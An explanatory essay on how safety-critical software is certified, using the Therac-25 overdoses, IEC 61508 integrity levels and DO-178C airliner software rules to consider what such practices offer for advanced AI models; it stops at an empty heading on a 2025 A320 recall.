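# Certifying safety-critical software: numerical safety requirements, independent verification, and what they offer for advanced AI models

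## What certification asks of safety-critical software

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. It steers airliners, shuts down nuclear reactors and controls the dose in radiotherapy machines. Certification is a formal decision by a regulator, or a body the regulator recognises, that a product meets stated safety requirements. Manufacturers in these fields generally cannot put a product into service without it. The decision often depends on a quantitative threshold, such as a maximum failure rate, and someone other than the manufacturer should have examined the supporting evidence.

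Engineers developed these practices for programs that people write line by line from requirements. Learned software instead gets its behaviour from training on data. It is an open question how many of these practices apply to learned software, especially to frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

Whether a program is safety-critical depends on what it controls. An altitude routine, for example, is safety-critical in an aircraft but not in a flight simulator. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that hazards always lie in a system's surroundings. For that reason, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane.

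### Why copies of a program fail together

A pump can fail because a bearing wears out, but two pumps seldom wear out in the same minute, so a second pump gives protection. Software does not wear out. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, attributes the vast majority of software problems to errors in design and development in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). Manufacturing software is only copying, so every copy works exactly like the original and contains the same mistakes. A faulty program can run correctly for years until some input sends it down the faulty branch. It then fails without warning, as does every copy that receives the same input.

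The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost this way on 4 June 1996. It had two units for measuring its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, a value related to horizontal velocity exceeded a limit in the program and the standby unit shut down. The active unit failed 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The software came from Ariane 4, on which that value could never grow so large because Ariane 4 built up horizontal velocity five times more slowly. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), blamed a culture in which engineers prepared only for random hardware failures. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

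A backup that runs different software, written by a separate team, helps more than a copy. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume the two versions will fail independently, so they cannot multiply two small failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail. The gain is probably real, but it is very hard to quantify.

Programs also change after someone has checked them. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those, a change made after the product first went on the market had introduced the defect.

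### From hazard to certificate

The autopilot function that holds an airliner at the altitude the pilot has selected illustrates how certification works. In this example, the airliner is flying between roughly 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where controllers keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically.

The work starts with hazard analysis. Engineers describe the function's environment (the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, the crew, the other traffic) and look for circumstances that could lead to harm. For example, the aircraft might drift towards the traffic above or below while its instruments show the correct altitude, or the autopilot might suddenly push the nose down. Remedies can also create new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in the electronics bay. Once engineers add it, they have to consider what happens when it fails.

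The safety requirements follow from the hazards and fix what the system must achieve. For this airspace, they appear in the FAA's *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum* (2019). The autopilot must stay within 65 feet of its altitude in level flight and calm air. The aircraft needs two independent systems for measuring altitude, and an alert when the displayed altitude differs from the selected one by more than 200 feet (300 feet for older designs). Altimeter failures that the crew would not notice by comparing instruments may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours. Even if two aircraft on neighbouring levels each had an altimeter error of 200 feet (the limit for newer designs) and a control error of 65 feet, all in the worst direction, they would pass 470 feet apart.

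Some requirements depend on how people act. The US rule on autopilots, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, prohibits the system from causing hazardous deviations in the flight path even when it malfunctions, assuming the pilot starts to correct within a reasonable time. If pilots take longer, the aircraft can be unsafe even if the software works as designed.

The specification then describes how the system will meet the requirements. For altitude hold, it might require the computer to read the altitude several times a second, compare it with the selected value and move the elevators accordingly, and to disconnect with a warning if the two altitude systems disagree by more than a set amount. Engineers often notice new hazards at this point and send them back to the earlier stages. Programmers then implement the specification by writing the code, which the manufacturer installs on the aircraft's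 computers.

Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. Reviewers read the code, tools analyse it without running it, and testers run it on inputs such as altitudes and observe what it does. The FDA considers testing necessary but usually not enough by itself, because most programs are too complex to test every path through them.

Validation checks that the specification is the right one for safe use in the real world. In an example from the FAA, engineers commonly tuned older autopilots to hold altitude within 65 feet, then found that the aircraft no longer kept an acceptable vertical path on an automatic approach to landing. Such an autopilot passes a test against the 65-foot requirement but is still wrong for the aircraft. Engineers begin validation as soon as they have written requirements and repeat it as the design changes, although most accounts place it late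 in the process.

In IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, validation means confirming that the system meets its safety requirements specification. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* objects that this leaves no term for software that meets its specification but behaves wrongly in circumstances nobody had considered. Ariane 5's software failed in this way. The supplier followed the specification it was given, which did not include the new rocket's trajectory.

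According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to requirements that did not address the hazards, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby present this as a summary of long experience and do not list the accidents, but if they are right, aviation checks code more reliably than it analyzes hazards.

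The last step is the regulator's decision. *Appendix G to Part 91*, a federal regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, sets out the procedure for the 1,000-foot airspace. The applicant submits a data package with documents that establish compliance and a description of the tests that will show each aircraft conforms. The head of the FAA must find that the aircraft meets the requirements, and gives written notice. Operators must then report any altitude error of 300 feet or more, and the FAA can restrict or withdraw their authority. Aircraft that broadcast their position automatically no longer need an application. The same technical limits apply to them, and the FAA measures how well they hold their height on ordinary flights, checking each one at least every 24 months. In some other industries, the evidence takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is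 safe enough for a particular use.

Artificial intelligence causes problems at both ends of this chain. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody understands learned systems well enough to specify them fully or verify them in the usual way. The developer of a general-purpose model also doesn't know where customers will use it, and so has no specific environment to examine for hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through representative applications in detail.

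### Two kinds of number

For a system that runs continuously, such as altitude hold, the natural measure is the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. For a protection system, which rarely has to act, the measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when needed. The altitude alert is closer to this second kind, since it only has to act when the aircraft strays.

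IEC 61508 has a scale for each, with four safety integrity levels (SILs). The ranges below come from a glossary by the software company itemis. Each range includes its lower figure and excludes its upper one.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand (function rarely needed) | Dangerous failures per hour (function in frequent or constant use) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
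| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so they roughly agree for a system that faces one demand a year. The equipment maker PR electronics gives that rate as the boundary between the two modes. A shutdown system that faces one demand a year and fails once in 1,000 demands will fail to protect its plant about once in 1,000 years. A continuous function that fails dangerously at 10⁻⁷ per hour does so about once in 1,100 years.

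Civil aviation has its own targets, the strictest of which allows about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The FAA's limit of one unnoticed altimeter failure per 100,000 hours would be just too loose for level 1 in the IEC table. This is presumably acceptable because a wrong altitude leads to a collision only if another aircraft is nearby.

Engineers disagree about what such numbers mean for software. itemis holds that they apply to random hardware failures, and that nobody can meaningfully put a probability on mistakes in a specification or a program. Other engineers do assign failure rates to software. They reason that the fault is fixed but the arrival of an input that triggers it is a matter of chance, so a program has a failure rate relative to its operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions it meets in real use. The second view is workable as long as people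 treat the rate as specific to that profile. The Ariane software's clean record on Ariane 4 was of very little use once the profile changed.

A rate estimated from tests also needs a confidence level, which is how often the statistical procedure would give a correct bound if someone repeated the testing many times. For the stricter levels, the testing required soon becomes impractical.

### Who does the checking

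Independent verification is checking by people who did not build the system and whose judgement, management and pay do not depend on those who did. NASA's software safety standard, reprinted in *IV&V Surveillance*, divides this independence into three parts. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in developing the system. Managerial independence means that they belong to a different organisation, choose what to examine and how, and report findings without needing the developer's approval. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls their budget, so the developer cannot stop the work by cutting its funding. This matters because, as the US National Academies observe, deadlines and tight budgets can push managers into reducing independent checks just when a project needs more of them.

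A developer's own testers can have the first kind of independence at most. The FDA accepts review by employees who had no part in the design, but says an independent evaluation is always better where possible. Such employees may know the product well and find many problems, but they still answer to the company that wants to ship it.

A hired assessor works for another firm and can also have managerial independence if the contract lets it choose its methods and report freely. But its client is usually the developer it is assessing. NASA faces this problem when it lets a contractor pick its own assessor, because the assessor's contract is then with the contractor rather than NASA. The agency therefore uses a surveillance team to follow the assessor's work and make sure the findings reach NASA.

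A state regulator can be independent in all three ways, and only the regulator can refuse the certificate, but it tends to have too few people. Even at NASA, development teams outnumber the independent checkers by orders of magnitude, so the checkers examine only the riskiest parts of the software. Regulators with the same shortage often delegate checking work to the manufacturer's own employees or to another body, which brings in expertise but gives up some independence.

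Reviewers' independence from the developers is not enough to make a review effective. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that reviews at every level, with outside experts present, had missed the software's limitations. It asked for external reviewers who would judge the substance of the arguments instead of confirming that the checks had been done.

### Requirements on results and on process

The 65-foot limit sets a result that an aircraft must achieve. Anyone can measure whether it does, and the manufacturer is free to choose the design. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2023) counts this freedom as an advantage of aviation's performance-based rules, because they adapt more easily than rules that prescribe a method.

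Process requirements concern how the developer works, including written requirements, code reviews, control over changes, and records that link each test to the requirement it covers. In aviation, the amount of this work depends on the software's design assurance level, which is based on how bad the consequences of a failure would be. IEC 61508 combines process requirements with numerical ones. The equipment maker ABB explains that a safety function reaches a given SIL only if it meets the numerical target and satisfies conditions on its architecture and how it is designed.

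Regulators use both numerical and process requirements because a careful process does not prove that the finished system is safe, and testing cannot confirm the strictest numbers in any practical amount of time. The numerical requirements set how safe the system has to be, while the process requirements address the design mistakes that measurement is likely to miss.

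## The Therac-25 radiation machine: a safety number without evidence

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Three died as a result. The manufacturer, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had calculated that some of the dangerous failures had a probability as low as one in 100 billion. The calculation left out software errors, although the machine's safety depended almost entirely on its software.

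No official body investigated the accidents as a whole. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed them from lawsuits, letters and the files of US and Canadian regulators. They could not get direct information about how AECL managed its software development, so they had to infer most of it.

### Software in place of interlocks

A medical accelerator fires a beam of electrons. The electrons treat shallow tumours directly. For deeper tumours, they strike a target and produce X-rays, which pass through a cone-shaped filter that evens out the dose. The filter absorbs so much radiation that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment.

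The Therac-25 could treat patients with either X-rays or electrons. A turntable moved a target and filter into the beam for X-ray treatment, or magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. In a third position, used with the beam off, a mirror and a lamp helped the operator line up the patient. The basic hazard of such a machine is that the beam could fire at full strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

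AECL had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Both were existing accelerators with a computer added for convenience. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks that kept it off unless the equipment was in position. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing parts of the earlier machines' software and leaving very little documentation.

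### The six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are estimates, and clinics that later simulated the faults got very different results.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer in November |
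| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Skin grafts, minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 4,000–25,000 | Brain injury; died after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April, already terminally ill with cancer |

The operators had little chance of noticing. The machine stopped so often that a therapist at one clinic counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most stops were harmless, and the operator could resume by pressing one key, up to five times in a row. At Hamilton, the display showed "no dose" after the first attempt, so the operator pressed the key four more times.

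### How quick editing caused the Tyler overdoses

Both Tyler patients were due to receive electrons. Each time, the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake and corrected it. She was experienced and fast, and this is what set off the fault:

1. The operator enters "x" and moves the cursor down to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard program sets a flag that means data entry is complete.
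2. The set-up program looks up the beam settings for X-rays and begins to adjust the magnets that bend the beam. This takes about eight seconds.
3. During the adjustment, the program should keep checking for edits. It does so only while a second flag is on, and a programming mistake turns that flag off after the first of several short delays. The program then misses any later edit.
4. Within the eight seconds, the operator moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line. The screen now shows an electron treatment, and a separate program moves the turntable to the electron position.
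5. The set-up program finishes with the magnets, finds the data-entry flag on and goes to the next stage. It never looks up the electron settings, and nothing in the software compares the beam settings with the turntable.

The screen showed "beam ready". When the operator turned the machine on, the patient received a concentrated beam at the current meant for X-rays. The beam overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose, so they registered far too low a dose. In March the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, with the message "Malfunction 54". The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired at the patient again.

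The Therac-20 contained the same mistake. At a University of Chicago teaching centre, its fuses blew, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students started practising on it. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance on that machine.

A different fault caused the 1987 overdose at Yakima. The software added one to a counter each time it repeated its set-up test, and skipped the turntable check whenever the counter read zero. The counter's maximum was 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command just as the counter read zero, and the beam came on with the turntable still in the alignment position. Nobody has established which faults caused the first three accidents.

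### Probabilities that left out the software

AECL analyzed the machine's safety in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a hazard, such as a beam of the wrong energy, and works back through possible causes to events simple enough for the analyst to assign each a probability. If several causes must occur together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, assuming they are independent. If any one cause is enough, the analyst can add the probabilities, which is approximately right when they are small.

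AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to one box in the tree, "Computer selects wrong energy", and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to another, "Computer selects wrong mode". It justified neither figure in its report. Leveson and Turner give no unit for the figures, but if AECL meant failures per hour, 10⁻¹¹ is one failure in about 11 million years.

In their stated assumptions, AECL's analysts wrote that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They attributed computer errors to faulty components and to random disturbances such as alpha particles. The figures in the boxes could therefore only cover hardware failures that happened to make the computer choose wrongly. At Tyler, the hardware was working and the computer ran its program as written.

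AECL had no test record that could have supplied the missing evidence. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even without any failures, that would be far too little to support a rate anywhere near these figures.

After the Hamilton accident, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected one of the small switches that sensed the turntable's position. They changed the design and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner guess that someone had multiplied the failure probability of a switch by those of the other interlocks. Such a calculation leaves out every other cause of overdoses. If the switches and the software had each caused half of the overdoses, for example,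 even perfect switches would only have halved the rate.

The accidents led AECL to do a further analysis, finished in 1988, which this time included the software. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a companion piece to Leveson and Turner's article, describes how AECL gave every software event the same "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour and justified it by the software's past performance. The piece objects that this is like giving every possible failure of a car the same rate. The past record was also poor evidence, because the machine had displayed low doses during overdoses and AECL had no system for following up reports of accidents. Still, 10⁻⁴ was more useful than 10⁻¹¹, because it at least showed that the software was a major source of risk. AECL also acknowledged in its report that the results depended on the rate chosen.

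### Who had checked

Leveson and Turner report no outside review of the software before the machine went on sale, and US rules did not require one. For the Therac-25, the FDA asked only for a premarket notification, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. This was a poor test for a machine whose main novelty was that software had replaced much of the safety hardware.

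The rules on reporting accidents were weak too. Manufacturers had to report deaths and serious injuries, but hospitals did not have to report anything, even to the manufacturer. Congress changed this in 1990, after government auditors had estimated that the FDA heard of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals.

This left AECL to judge complaints about its own machine. After the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist asked whether the beam could come on without being spread out. AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. When Yakima reported a strange striped burn in January 1986, AECL sent two pages of reasons why its machine could not have caused it. AECL added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it already knew about the one at Hamilton. The claimed improvement of five orders of magnitude,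 which had no evidence behind it, also helped stop an investigation at Yakima. The physicist there later wrote that the staff had ruled out a malfunction because of that claim.

After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers again said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault. An independent engineering firm found no such fault, and the clinic put the machine back into service. Four days later it injured the second patient. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

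### The repairs and the rules that followed

AECL's first remedy was a letter telling clinics to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over the switch. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. In May 1986, the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a plan of corrections, which went through five revisions. Clinics continued treating patients with the machine in the meantime. According to AECL's quality assurance manager, the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the 1987 Yakima accident, but nobody had installed them yet. The US and Canadian regulators did not have AECL recommend that clinics stop routine use until after the Yakima accident.

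The most important repair was a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. The old software waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The new circuit works independently of the software, so it protects the patient from faults nobody has found. AECL also added a separate turntable sensor and hardware interlocks, and changed the machine so that a dose malfunction ends the treatment instead of pausing it.

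An FDA official wrote in February 1987 that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. Once the new protections were in place, his colleague Ed Miller would not say that all the dangerous software problems were gone, but he was confident that the protections would prevent catastrophic results.

The FDA later extended its procedures and guidelines to software. According to its guidance on software validation, the legal duty to validate device software comes from a regulation that took effect in 1997. Yet more than twenty years after the Therac-25, devices with software were still injuring and killing patients in preventable ways, according to *Trustworthy Medical Device Software*, a paper for an Institute of Medicine workshop on premarket notification. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, calls the FDA's later follow-through weak and thinks the agency puts more effort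 into collecting accident reports than into preventing accidents.

### What a sound number would have caught

An analyst in 1983 had no evidence for a low software failure rate, so an honest one would have had to leave the boxes empty or enter a pessimistic number. Either choice would have exposed the design problem, which was that the software alone could select the wrong energy. However good the switches were, the hazard was at least as likely as a software error of that kind. The obvious remedy was to put back the hardware interlocks.

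A realistic overdose rate would also have undermined AECL's claims that an overdose was impossible. Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), the Therac-25 appendix to her textbook, notes that the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. With six known overdoses, the true rate was probably between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 treatments. A clinic could go years without an accident at that rate.

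No failure rate would have shown where the editing fault was, though. The rate also depended on how fast people typed, so the program could become more dangerous without any change to its code. The Tyler clinic treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident, and its operator typed faster with practice.

Leveson goes further and argues that nobody can assign probabilities to specific software flaws. In every software accident she has investigated or read about over 30 years, she writes, someone had used a risk assessment to argue that the accident could not happen. This is a serious warning about how people use such numbers, but accidents alone cannot show how often the assessments were right. She prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy lost a submarine about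 every three years before the programme began in 1963, and by 2017 it had lost none that the programme covered. The record is impressive, although it doesn't isolate the effect of excluding probabilities. A milder rule that allowed probabilities but required evidence for them would also have ruled out the Therac-25 figures.

### What an outside reviewer would have caught

Outsiders looked at the design in 1985, after the Hamilton accident. A consultant hired by the clinic's parent foundation recommended a turntable sensor independent of the computer. Gordon Symonds of Canada's radiation protection bureau recommended that dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment, so that operators could no longer resume it by pressing one key. Both men could see, without knowing about the programming mistakes, that the machine depended too much on its software.

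The bureau asked AECL for these changes in November 1985. AECL reduced the number of permitted restarts from five to three but installed no independent interlock. Four of the six overdoses came after that request. The turntable sensor, connected to an interlock, would probably have prevented the last overdose. It might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the right position for electrons but the beam settings were wrong. Symonds's change, however, should have prevented the first Tyler patient's second exposure.

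A reviewer reading the code might well have missed both faults. For the 1988 analysis, AECL hired an outside consultant to inspect the most dangerous functions. The consultant found no improper paths in the code for spreading the beam and selecting its energy, but the code was so complex and the time so short that the inspection gave little confidence that there were none. That doubt was enough for AECL to make the machine safer by adding interlocks for both functions.

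Independent review also requires access to the software. When users asked for an independent evaluation of the software in March 1987, AECL's quality assurance manager replied that this "might not be possible". He said two outside experts had already reviewed the software but could not name them, and he refused to give users the source code.

J. A. Rawlinson, of the Ontario Cancer Institute, proposed that an independent panel analyse the safety of every new type of accelerator before its first use. The timing of this analysis matters as much as its independence. The Canadian bureau had legal powers over the Therac-25, and Symonds believed it would eventually have forced AECL to comply, but its demands were still pending five months later, when the Tyler patients were injured.

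## Airliner software and the one-in-a-billion target

Regulators ask that the worst failures on an airliner have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. That is nearly as small as the figures AECL put in its fault tree, but aviation regulators do not let a manufacturer claim such a number for software. Instead, the manufacturer has to show that it developed the software under rules that get stricter as the consequences of failure get worse.

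The US rule for large aircraft is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching rule, CS 25.1309. Both require the manufacturer to list the ways the aircraft's functions could fail, alone and in combination, and to grade each of these "failure conditions" by its effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it. The grade limits how often the condition may occur.

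| Severity | Typical effect | Expected occurrence | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Never in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
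| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, or passengers in distress and possibly injured | Several times in the life of a number of aircraft | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | About 10⁻³ or less |

A fifth class, for failures with no effect on safety, has no frequency limit. The US regulation defines the permitted frequencies only in words. The numbers come from FAA guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which allows failures in the two strictest classes to exceed their limits by up to a factor of three because data on component failures are imprecise.

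A catastrophic condition must also never result from a single failure, however unlikely. A manufacturer cannot meet this requirement by arguing that a valve will stick only once in ten billion hours. The FAA counts any set of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so two computers that could both fail from the same design mistake do not count as two layers of protection. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree simply will not happen, but it forbids manufacturers from using probabilities to argue for one. The single-failure rule protects the aircraft against bad estimates, because even if a part turns out to be a thousand times less reliable than its maker calculated, its failure alone should not cause a crash.

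### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. As the FAA tells the history, the British Civil Aviation Authority reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. Accidents of that kind should therefore stay below 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour.
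3. An aircraft has at most 100 different system failures that could cause a catastrophe. If they share the allowance equally, each gets 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The British authority added the third step because summing the probabilities of every hazard on Concorde had proved impractical. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the values since.

All three inputs are rough, and the hundred conditions were an assumption. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended risk. For a large fleet, the limit is also less strict than it looks. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a condition exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of occurring in those 60 million hours, and a hundred such conditions would cause about six crashes. The FAA says that the figures are not accident-rate goals and that it keeps them because the safety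 achieved in service has been acceptable. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ also does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the catastrophic failure can happen.

### Hidden failures and the 2024 revision

Some aircraft backups can fail without anyone noticing. Until recently, under US rules, the FAA could certify an aircraft on which one such hidden failure, combined with a second failure, could cause a catastrophe. The FAA revised the rules in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024 and requires manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures where practical and otherwise to minimise how long they can stay hidden.

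The revision is strictest where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could go undetected for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical. Once one part has failed undetected, the chance of catastrophe must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The undetected failures that could combine with any given second failure must have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

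If a backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of action and the main system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the combined failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. A backup that is out of action 10% of the time, paired with a main system that fails at 10⁻⁸ per hour, gives the same rate, but the new rule prohibits this combination. The manufacturer can no longer make up for a poor backup with a very optimistic figure for the main system.

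EASA had adopted similar criteria in January 2020. The FAA first proposed a somewhat different version, then moved closer to the European text after manufacturers and other regulators complained that applicants would have to prove the same design safe twice. The two still differ on jammed flight controls. The US revision exempts jams from the probability limits because the FAA does not think anyone can practically determine how likely they are. A separate rule requires that the aircraft can still fly and land safely with a jam. EASA exempts jams only from the ban on single failures.

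### Levels instead of numbers for software

The FAA does not ask for probabilities of crew errors, because it considers them infeasible to calculate, and it treats software mistakes similarly. It calls a mistake in requirements, design or code an "error", which can cause a failure but is not itself one. The numerical limits apply to hazards that the FAA calls "statistically controllable", such as failures of components with known failure rates.

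Testing cannot cover every state of a complex system, let alone confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. For such systems, the FAA instead accepts development assurance, a planned set of activities for finding and correcting errors.

For software, manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (2011), a standard from the US body RTCA, though they may propose another method. Each program gets a design assurance level from A to E according to the worst failure condition it could contribute to. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how many of those it must meet "with independence".

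| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | With independence | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing, change control and quality assurance. For example, one objective is that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. The developer records evidence for each objective, and the regulator or its representatives review it.

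Level A has only two more objectives than level B, one for the stricter test coverage and one for machine code that can't be traced back to the source code. The larger difference is that 12 more objectives require independence at level A. Under DO-178C, verification is independent if someone other than the item's author does it. That person can be a colleague on the same project, so the standard guarantees technical independence at most. At levels C and D, independence is required only for quality assurance, which checks whether the developers followed their own plans.

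DO-178C also warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so analysts cannot use it to put a software failure rate in a fault tree. The tree for a modern airliner has numbers for failures of sensors, wiring and processors, but none for software errors. AECL also left out such numbers in its analysis of the Therac-25 and put nothing in their place, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to meet the software objectives and consider whether one design mistake could disable several systems at once. Even so, a calculated figure of 10⁻⁹ excludes software errors, so it is not the total probability of a catastrophe.

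### The strictest test coverage

The coverage criterion for level A is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a point where the program can take one of two paths, and its conditions are the yes-or-no questions that determine which. Testers must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same.

Take a made-up program that allows reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, if the pilot has selected it and either the landing gear is compressed or the wheels are turning. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

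| Test | Pilot has selected it | Gear compressed | Wheels turning | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Blocked |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in the pilot's selection, tests 1 and 3 only in the landing gear, and tests 2 and 3 only in the wheels. The outcome changes within each pair.

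Level B requires only that the decision come out both true and false, so tests 1 and 4 would be enough. If the programmer had mistakenly reversed the wheel check, so that the program looked for wheels that were not turning, tests 1 and 4 would still give the right results, but tests 2 and 3 would fail and expose the mistake.

MC/DC saves more tests as the number of conditions grows. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC usually needs about 11 tests. Developers write the tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. A gap in coverage may mean that a test is missing, or that the code does something the requirements don't call for. MC/DC depends on decisions written in the code, which a trained neural network mostly lacks.

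Coverage cannot show that the decision itself is wrong. In test 3, the program blocks reverse thrust because it classifies the aircraft as airborne. But an aircraft on the ground can produce the same inputs if its gear is not fully compressed and its wheels are sliding on water. The test would pass, yet the pilot of that aircraft would be unable to use reverse thrust.

### What the accident record supports

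Something similar happened to an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in 1993. Daniel Jackson of MIT gives a simplified account in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*. The software was meant to prevent reverse thrust in the air, but the requirement was to disable reverse thrust unless sensors detected the wheels turning. The wheels didn't turn as the aircraft slid along the wet runway, so the software disabled reverse thrust as specified, and the aircraft ran off the end. Jackson thinks engineers might have noticed the flaw if they had stated the requirement in terms of whether the aircraft was on the ground.

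The accident fits Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that failures of modern aircraft come from faulty requirements, never from software errors that verification should have caught. They find this record notable because the methods behind it are elementary. Developers mainly review code, analyse it with tools and test it, and use very little mathematical proof. The work is slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do it.

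Jackson is more sceptical that the prescribed practices deserve the credit. Writing about DO-178B, the previous edition, he calls MC/DC extremely costly and says that studies have not yet confirmed its benefits. DO-178C kept the criterion. More generally, he objects that certification standards make developers apply the same, often outdated, techniques everywhere and produce large amounts of paperwork of doubtful value. He wants developers to submit something close to a safety case, with direct evidence that an outside certifier can check.

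Both views can be right. Aviation also has redundant computers, trained pilots, experienced engineers and investigators who examine every serious accident. Nearly all manufacturers follow the same standard, so the effect of MC/DC can't be measured against a comparable fleet built without it. The safety record is good evidence for aviation's approach as a whole but weak evidence for any one of the 71 objectives.

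The claim also depends on how people classify failures. If a program does something dangerous that its requirements did not rule out, that counts as a requirements fault, even if a more imaginative tester could have found the problem. The claim covers only accidents, so a software defect that an aircraft survives does not count against it.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

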